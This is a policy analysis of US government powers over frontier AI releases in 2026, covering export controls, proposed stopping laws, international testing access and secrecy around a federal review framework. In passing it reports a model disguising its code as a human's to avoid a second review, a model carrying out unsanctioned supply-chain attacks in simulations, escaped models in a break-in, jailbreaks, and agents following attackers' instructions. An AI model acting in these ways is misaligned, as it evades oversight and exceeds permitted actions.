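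The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier work. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned both progress on the risks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases, so outsiders can't tell whether the better filter alone would have been enough.

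### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about the model on June 24. On June 26, the same day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to a group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group consisted of around 20 government-approved organisations, which OpenAI did not name.

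Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company had still agreed to it, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary. OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But it said cooperating was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the models became generally available the next day.

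The government delayed general access to GPT-5.6 by 13 days without issuing an order. No jailbreak or other specific danger had become public, and officials had not yet finished the framework for such reviews.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of technology with both military and civilian uses. The department usually does this by publishing rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein notes that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are fast enough for an emergency, but they are confidential, so outside experts can't point out mistakes. Other agencies also didn't formally review the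 Anthropic decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), saw a factual basis for this risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

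It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A control on the model's weights would be the easiest to justify, because sending a copy abroad is an export, and giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights would probably count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected them. It would have locked out some of Anthropic's own researchers, possibly including people it needed to fix the jailbreak.

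Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead treat certain answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Fable 5's filters are meant to do. It would justify blocking the whole model only if the filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

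The remaining possibility is that remote use counts as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if those users didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department lacks the power now. That is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency arguably already has.

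The government could reply that remote use lets foreigners copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the regulations, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form that computers run) isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every use of a model an export.

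Lawyers therefore disagree about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with the model as a release of its technology. The critics seem to be right about ordinary use. An employee in Canada who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract learns nothing about the model's design or about hacking. The government has a better case for controlling the model's weights and particular dangerous answers, but neither argument would support the order Lutnick issued.

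A court may never settle the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Future challengers also can't use the usual law on challenging federal agencies, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from it. They have to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

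### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people get permission before they publish. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that officials couldn't require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program's source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so the decision isn't binding.

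Programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections either way. A developer that wanted to publish open weights would have a stronger free-speech claim than Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret and sells a service. Anthropic's customers, however, could argue that a ban on release stopped them from receiving information.

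Legion argues in its lawsuit that the models' output counts as "informational materials", which Congress exempted from controls under a separate sanctions law. The Commerce Department didn't rely on that law, so the exemption may not help Legion. The export regulations have their own exception for widely published software, but a model that people can use only through a company's servers doesn't clearly qualify.

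If courts treated a restriction on a model as a restriction on speech, the government's procedure would matter as much as its reasons. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter would fail this test because it had no end date and left Anthropic to bring any challenge itself.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

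The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval to release a model although no law requires it. For this to be true, developers of leading models would generally have to wait for approval and expect a penalty for releasing without it. It would not be enough for this to happen to one company in an emergency.

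The best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress thinks the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That could plausibly explain why OpenAI gave up its planned open launch, but not why it approached the government, since those talks began earlier.

The evidence that developers face a penalty is less direct. Anthropic had worked with American officials for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, so it hadn't skipped a government review. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, with legal penalties, on Anthropic alone because, by the government's account, the company refused to withdraw the model after the launch. Other developers could still learn from this that a request from the department can become an order within a day or so.

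The administration can cite the June 2026 order's clause against mandatory licensing. But Lutnick relied on export law, so citing the clause doesn't rebut the claim about what officials do.

Later releases haven't settled whether developers still need the government's permission for a general release. They clearly follow many of its requests about early access. Officials continued to approve which organisations could have early access to covered models, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily withheld new models from UK AISI so that American agencies could test them first. No export order against another developer's model has become public, and the framework doesn't cover open-weight models.

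The term "de facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated GPT-5.6, but it is unproven as a description of the system since August. It would be tested if a developer released a covered model over officials' objections. If no developer ever does, that could be because officials and developers agree, or because developers are afraid to refuse. It would be easier to tell which if the government published the framework.

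A licensing law might give companies more certainty than they have now, because an applicant for an ordinary licence knows what to submit and which office decides. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes companies dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy. Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile after it lifted the controls.

### What the threat of a ban does to candour

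In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an anonymous cyber lawyer asked why a developer would collaborate with the government after the suspension. Anthropic had let officials test its safeguards before release, and that didn't prevent the suspension. But the company afterward promised to share more with officials, so the threat of a ban can also lead to disclosure.

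The effect probably depends on how likely someone else is to reveal the problem. Suppose a ban like the one in June would cost a developer $350 million, which is 19 days of sales in the earlier example of a model that adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue. The developer finds a weakness and thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will ban the model if it tells them, so telling them costs $70 million on average. If it stays silent and someone else reports the weakness, officials will certainly impose the ban. If the chance of such a report is 50%, silence costs $175 million on average and the developer would lose less by telling officials, but at 10% silence costs $35 million on average and the developer saves money by hiding the weakness.

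A threat of this kind should therefore make companies more open about jailbreaks of public products, which outsiders like Amazon's researchers can find, and more secretive about models that only their own staff use. This is a problem for governments, because they depend most on developers for information about internal use. The example leaves out fines, lawsuits and conscience, all of which favour disclosure. Officials can also encourage disclosure by treating companies that report their own problems more leniently. If a voluntary report had only a 5% chance of leading to a ban, reporting would cost the developer $17.5 million on average, and it should report the weakness even if outsiders had only a 10% chance of finding it.

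Companies would also find it easier to report jailbreaks if they knew which ones officials considered serious. The scale that Anthropic proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find out about it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first two. It might have scored higher on ease of use, since it reportedly involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. A government would need to check such scores itself, because developers have an interest in low ones.

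### Proposals for a lawful power

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a law that would let the government stop dangerous models. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter release, with protections against political favouritism. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses the essay alongside the ban that followed. Anthropic said that it still supported such a power but that the June order was neither transparent nor fair.

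The company's detailed framework, Anthropic (2026), offers legislators several options. One would require an agency to ask a court to stop a model. Another would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. Under this second option, Amazon's report would not have been enough to remove Fable 5 unless an evaluator had agreed that the risk was significant. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, gives outside evaluators no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

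Two bills in Congress would create a federal power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a model after an incident.

| | June 2026 export controls | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
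|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Risk that the model reaches foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | None specified |
| Reasons | Legal citations | Preliminary basis at first, then written findings of fact | Report to Congress |
| Developer's recourse | Negotiation, or a lawsuit on limited grounds | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
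| Maximum penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act has the more careful procedure. The bill would require the Secretary to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, unless the danger is too urgent (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

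If this bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have struggled to justify the ban on Fable 5. The bill defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as California does. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests suggest that other models offered the same help. But a temporary order needs only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days, so Lutnick could perhaps have kept Fable 5 offline for longer than the actual 19 days.

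The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not have covered the Amazon jailbreak. It limits orders to incidents that have occurred outside structured testing. Officials couldn't use it to prevent the first serious attack with a new model, and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test.

The same bill also defines an incident broadly enough to include a model concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody is harmed. Mythos 5's attempt to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review might have qualified. The order would have to be proportionate, but a company that petitioned against it would automatically lose if the Secretary didn't answer within five days.

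The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It has not drafted a bill. It wants these protections to apply no matter which law officials use to restrict a model.

### The case against a stopping power

One objection is that officials will often know too little to use such a power well. Amodei acknowledges this argument, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, but thinks the dangers are now clear enough to outweigh it. The Fable 5 episode gives the objection some support, since officials apparently treated a minor jailbreak as a serious one. Independent testing would reduce the problem, but testers also disagree, and a developer can lose weeks of sales during the tests.

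Others distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Testing and legal advice do cost a small company proportionately more, but exemptions for smaller developers would address much of this problem. Anthropic's framework, for example, would exempt developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* raises a different worry about the June 2026 order, that broad discretion lets a president reward allies and punish adversaries. That risk is a good reason to require written findings and quick access to a court.

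A ban also has drawbacks abroad and may not reduce the danger much. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses. American officials can't switch those models off. If the Chinese models are only several months behind, banning a leading American model gives defenders limited time to prepare and takes away a tool that could help them.

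The government already has the power to stop a release, which weakens these objections. It used that power in June, and as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), nobody has settled who should make the decision or on what evidence. Rejecting both bills would leave that power unchanged.

But federal officials would have to use the FRONTIER Act only when they restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could cite it again and avoid the Act's time limits and its required findings and hearing. Congress could prevent this by applying the same protections to every federal order that takes a model off the market, as the Center for American Progress proposes.

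## Sharing information with other governments

Attackers can use a frontier model against a hospital or a bank in any country, but most countries have no authority over the model's developer. The three leading developers are all American. What other governments learn about these developers' models depends largely on what the companies choose to share and, since the summer of 2026, on what the White House lets them share.

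### The options for other countries

A government can negotiate directly with developers, as Britain has. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that UK AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the United States was the only other country with such access, Sandle reported. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with UK AISI similar to its American one, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Few countries could do the same, because developers get skilled testing from the British institute in return, and a government without expert staff has little to offer them.

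A large market gives a government a different kind of leverage, because it can make safety information a condition of sale, as the EU does. In the earlier example, a new model adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue, so each day of worldwide delay costs $18.5 million. If a country that provides 1% of the company's sales demanded a test before release, withholding the model there would cost about $17 million a quarter, less than one day's worldwide delay. For a market that provides 20% of sales, the loss would be $340 million a quarter, and the company would do better to accept a worldwide delay of up to 18 days. But it could also release the model elsewhere first, so even a large market has limited influence over timing.

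Governments can also regulate the companies within their reach. In October, Narayan planned to amend a British cybersecurity bill to impose stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, according to a Telegraph report summarised by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. An operator that has been breached can tell officials what the attacker did, but often doesn't know which model the attacker used.

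Allied governments share some of what they know. On June 22, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies form the Five Eyes alliance, jointly warned that the newest AI was about to make hacking much more powerful, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). A public warning can persuade companies to act faster, but it can't replace test results on a particular model.

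Anyone can read a published report. On September 28, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the target gets from someone else.) Officials in Nairobi could read this as soon as officials in Washington could, but OpenAI had already released the model.

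### The request to let American agencies test first

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

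A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and added that the developers were "American companies". The evidence that the policy applied to every model is mixed. Consistent with it, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations on September 1 and said it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release at around the same time. Either American testers had already finished with that model, or the government applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

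Both companies had launched new models on September 22, two days before Politico's report. Kelly noted that these were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on general sale, UK AISI can test it like any other customer. With a delay, it therefore loses the time before release, and perhaps the deeper access that developers give official testers.

Asking to go first can have the same effect as asking for a ban. Suppose American testers keep a model for 30 days and UK AISI needs 14. If both test at once, the developer can release the model on day 30. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, the developer must either postpone the release to day 44, which would cost $259 million in the earlier example, or release the model without the British results.

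Some critics had already taken the loss of Mythos 5.1 as evidence that Britain's arrangement was too weak. Ed Newton-Rex, an AI campaigner, wrote that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". A British testing law would help if a company were reluctant to share a model, but it would help less if the White House were reluctant. If American officials told a developer to withhold a model, the developer could obey both governments by not selling it in Britain.

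The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. The reversal covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Butcher's summary. The British government confirmed the next day that its testers would keep their early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

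Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified because, if Mythos 5.1 was part of the same policy, the administration had changed its position twice in about six weeks.

### Which governments got Mythos

All eleven partners that Anthropic named when it announced Mythos were American. One was a commercial bank, JPMorganChase, but none was a central bank. A foreign central bank that wanted to check its payment systems with the model would have needed help from Anthropic, one of the partners or a government that had access.

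| | First known briefing or access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Private warnings by March 29; the NSA was using Mythos by late April | Early access to later models, under the June 2026 order and CAISI's agreements |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI published its first tests by April 13 | Tested Mythos 5, but reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| Germany | Talks with Anthropic in April, without a chance to test | Part of the EU's negotiations |
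| European Union | Offer of access in early June, lost within days | Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 on September 10, without access to 5.1 |

Chatham House reported that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but that the US export controls of June 12 ended the offer. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that month at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Chatham House described attempts there to renegotiate a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the export controls and reached no firm conclusion.

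The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 three months after its release and nine days after Anthropic released its successor. If open-weight models catch up with Mythos 5 in four to seven months, the lag UK AISI measured for other models, ENISA had one to four months to learn from its tests before anyone could download a comparable model. ENISA could already test Fable 5, the public version of the same model, which had been back on sale since July.

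It probably helped that ENISA advises on security and doesn't enforce the AI Act. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, which may be one reason companies have been so open with UK AISI. In August, Narayan told Sandle that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. If Britain does regulate them, it may need to keep the testers separate from the regulator.

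Good relations with Washington did not protect British access in June. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption from the export controls, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the rules for every country at once, which they did on June 30.

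Canada had less to bargain with than Britain. It has its own AI institute and belongs to the Five Eyes, but according to Narayan it lacked Britain's early access to nearly all Western models. When Canadian officials joined the alliance's warning on June 22, the United States was barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The allies may have told each other much more than they told the public. Still, Canada's testers couldn't legally use those two models, so Canada would have had to rely on what the Americans chose to share about them.

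### What the network of AI institutes exchanges

Governments that cannot get early access to models can still pool their expertise. By November 2025, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had followed Britain in setting up state-backed AI institutes, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

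In practice the members mainly exchange methods. In their first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. A later exercise covered ten languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili or Telugu.

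This work makes it easier for governments to trust each other's results. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model because they worded their questions differently or allowed different numbers of attempts, and they need to discover this before a disagreement matters. Institutes also share tools. UK AISI publishes free software called optstop, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, so that a small institute can save computing power.

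But anyone can download Llama, so testing it together didn't require anyone to share secrets. The network can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and it doesn't legally require members to tell each other about dangers they learn of.

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. This let each institute check the other's work before the public had the models. In September 2026 the White House wanted the Americans to finish testing before the British started, which would have removed much of that benefit.

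### Reasons for secrecy and their cost

Officials have good reason to keep test questions classified, but they can usually share a result without revealing the test. For example, an ally's hospitals would benefit from knowing that an upcoming model can break into a certain kind of network, even if they weren't told how the testers found out.

Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. A foreign institute might learn how a company's safeguards work, and some countries have their own developers, such as Mistral in France, that would want this information. Testing on the developer's own servers reduces this risk, as does a contract that limits what testers may keep.

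The risk of theft is a good reason to be careful with copies of a model's weights, but it may be a weaker reason to exclude allies than it seems. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that developers' own security was not good enough to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, an adversary that can't steal a model from the UK government could still try to steal it from the developer.

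The best argument for secrecy is that defenders need time. A case from December 2026 shows both the strength of that argument and the drawback of secrecy. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the NSA publicly called for an immediate move to newer standards that don't have these weaknesses.

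Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods. That decision seems right, because attackers could use the methods before most organisations had replaced their systems. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew about the flaws first, do not expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

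However, banks and ministries around the world use much of the same cryptography. A government that got no private warning of the weaknesses lost weeks or months of planning time. It also had to judge the urgency from public statements, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. A foreign government might also wonder whether American spies had used the weaknesses before they became public. Nobody has produced evidence that they did, but a government without early warning couldn't rule it out.

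Exclusion may also push countries toward other suppliers. RUSI argues that the June cut-off, which showed that allies could lose a frontier model overnight, strengthens the case for national and open-weight models. A group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials would have less influence over the safety of these models.

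RUSI also cautions against overrating early access. Tests before release reveal only part of what a model can do, and a country can improve basic defences, such as login controls and resistance to phishing, without seeing the model. Being left out is therefore less of a disadvantage, but it is still one. Narayan said that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, which a country without such models would have had to look for more slowly.

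The case for secrecy is therefore strong for attack methods, test questions and weights, but much weaker for a brief warning to an ally's cybersecurity agency about what a coming model can do and when it will be released. Such a warning reveals little that the public won't soon discover, and it might give the ally several weeks to fix its most exposed systems.

### The United States and China

Rival governments have less reason to trust each other with test results, but both can gain from hearing about accidents. OpenAI took a week to connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in. If escaped models had instead entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might have spent that week believing the US government was responsible.

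After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. For the channel to work, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon to report one and who receives the reports. They would also need their own developers to tell them about incidents in time, which current reporting laws don't guarantee.

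Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the public knows about the results mostly from general statements and officials' remarks. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement commits a government to any specific action.

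Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The leaders may have agreed and preferred not to write it down. But without a text, the two sides could later disagree about whether a human who approves a list of targets in advance is "involved" in each strike. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a written account of a meeting between President Biden and Xi that included a much narrower commitment, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

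Even a well-designed channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary asked to speak to China's defense minister, who declined the call.

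## Holding governments to account for what they learn and decide

Like foreign governments, members of Congress, smaller companies and the public are outsiders to the American review of frontier models. They don't know what the testers have found or which rules officials follow. In the summer of 2026, developers agreed to give the Trump administration more information about their models. During the same period, the administration began sharing less with the public.

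### The halt to CAISI's reports

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only a handful had led to public reports. In late 2024, it and UK AISI released the results of their joint tests of two American models. In September 2025, it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions. A business choosing between the models could use that information.

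In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put that month's order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

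Officials finished the voluntary framework around August 1, which would have been a natural time for CAISI to resume publishing its reports. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. CAISI had still not resumed by November 8, according to ABC News.

CAISI's staff had also begun to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the agency more money and attention. If CAISI published its reports, outsiders could look for signs of softening by comparing them with UK AISI's results for the same models. Americans can currently learn more about some American models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from the British government than from their own.

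### Who has seen the framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. The official said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) later used against the government.

The next day, officials told OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies they briefed that the text would stay private. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials said they were keeping the document secret for national security reasons and because it might change, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal.

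The decision to keep the framework private drew objections from people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, called the framework "the rulebook" for keeping companies from endangering the public and said it couldn't work if only the companies knew its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than under Biden. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both, along with Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its work. They can't tell whether their fears are justified without reading the framework.

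Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute made a more basic objection in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). Governments test products partly so that the public can trust them, and a secret test gives the public nothing to rely on. Outsiders, he points out, can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the testers were incompetent or because the company had political friends. They have the same doubt when officials object to a model. Londoño is right about public trust, but a secret test can still make people safer if the developer fixes what the testers find.

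State legislators also have a practical interest in the framework. California State Senator Josh Becker filed a declaration supporting the lawsuit described below. The plaintiff argued that California's legislature had to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already asked of developers.

### Smaller companies

The White House shares details of the review only with companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that uninvited companies might stay out because they know too little about it.

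Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models because the government had apparently approved them. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. They avoid a delay by being exempt, but they also can't offer nervous customers, such as banks, whatever reassurance a review gives. These are predictions, and no company has publicly shown that it lost business this way. Most small developers are also unlikely to have a model advanced enough for the review.

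Companies that build products on other firms' models could lose more. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months, and one of two competing software companies gets each model two weeks early as a trusted partner. That company would have the better model for nearly a quarter of the year. Its rival might not know about the early access, and couldn't apply for it without knowing how officials choose partners.

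Two people in this position supported the lawsuit. Tom Chavez (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026) helps run a San Francisco studio that founds and invests in AI start-ups. Arthur Rothrock (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026) runs Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It also asked for the same information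 about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describes how four agencies responded to the group's requests. The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office told the group to deliver its request another way. The Treasury and the export-control bureau didn't acknowledge the requests within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether a request is urgent.

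The group sued the four agencies in Washington on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The draft order it submitted to the court (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish their searches by September 15. By September 30, they would have had to hand over the records and justify anything they withheld. The group said it wasn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds.

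Protect Democracy's main argument for urgency was that officials would apply the framework to several more models while an ordinary request waited to be processed. Congress was also deciding whether to renew the legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without that protection, so legislators were being asked to support a programme whose terms they hadn't seen. Protect Democracy also compared the government unfavourably with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. Outside researchers trying to prevent another such incident couldn't find out whether the government's review tested for that kind of behaviour.

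The science office released the first records in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

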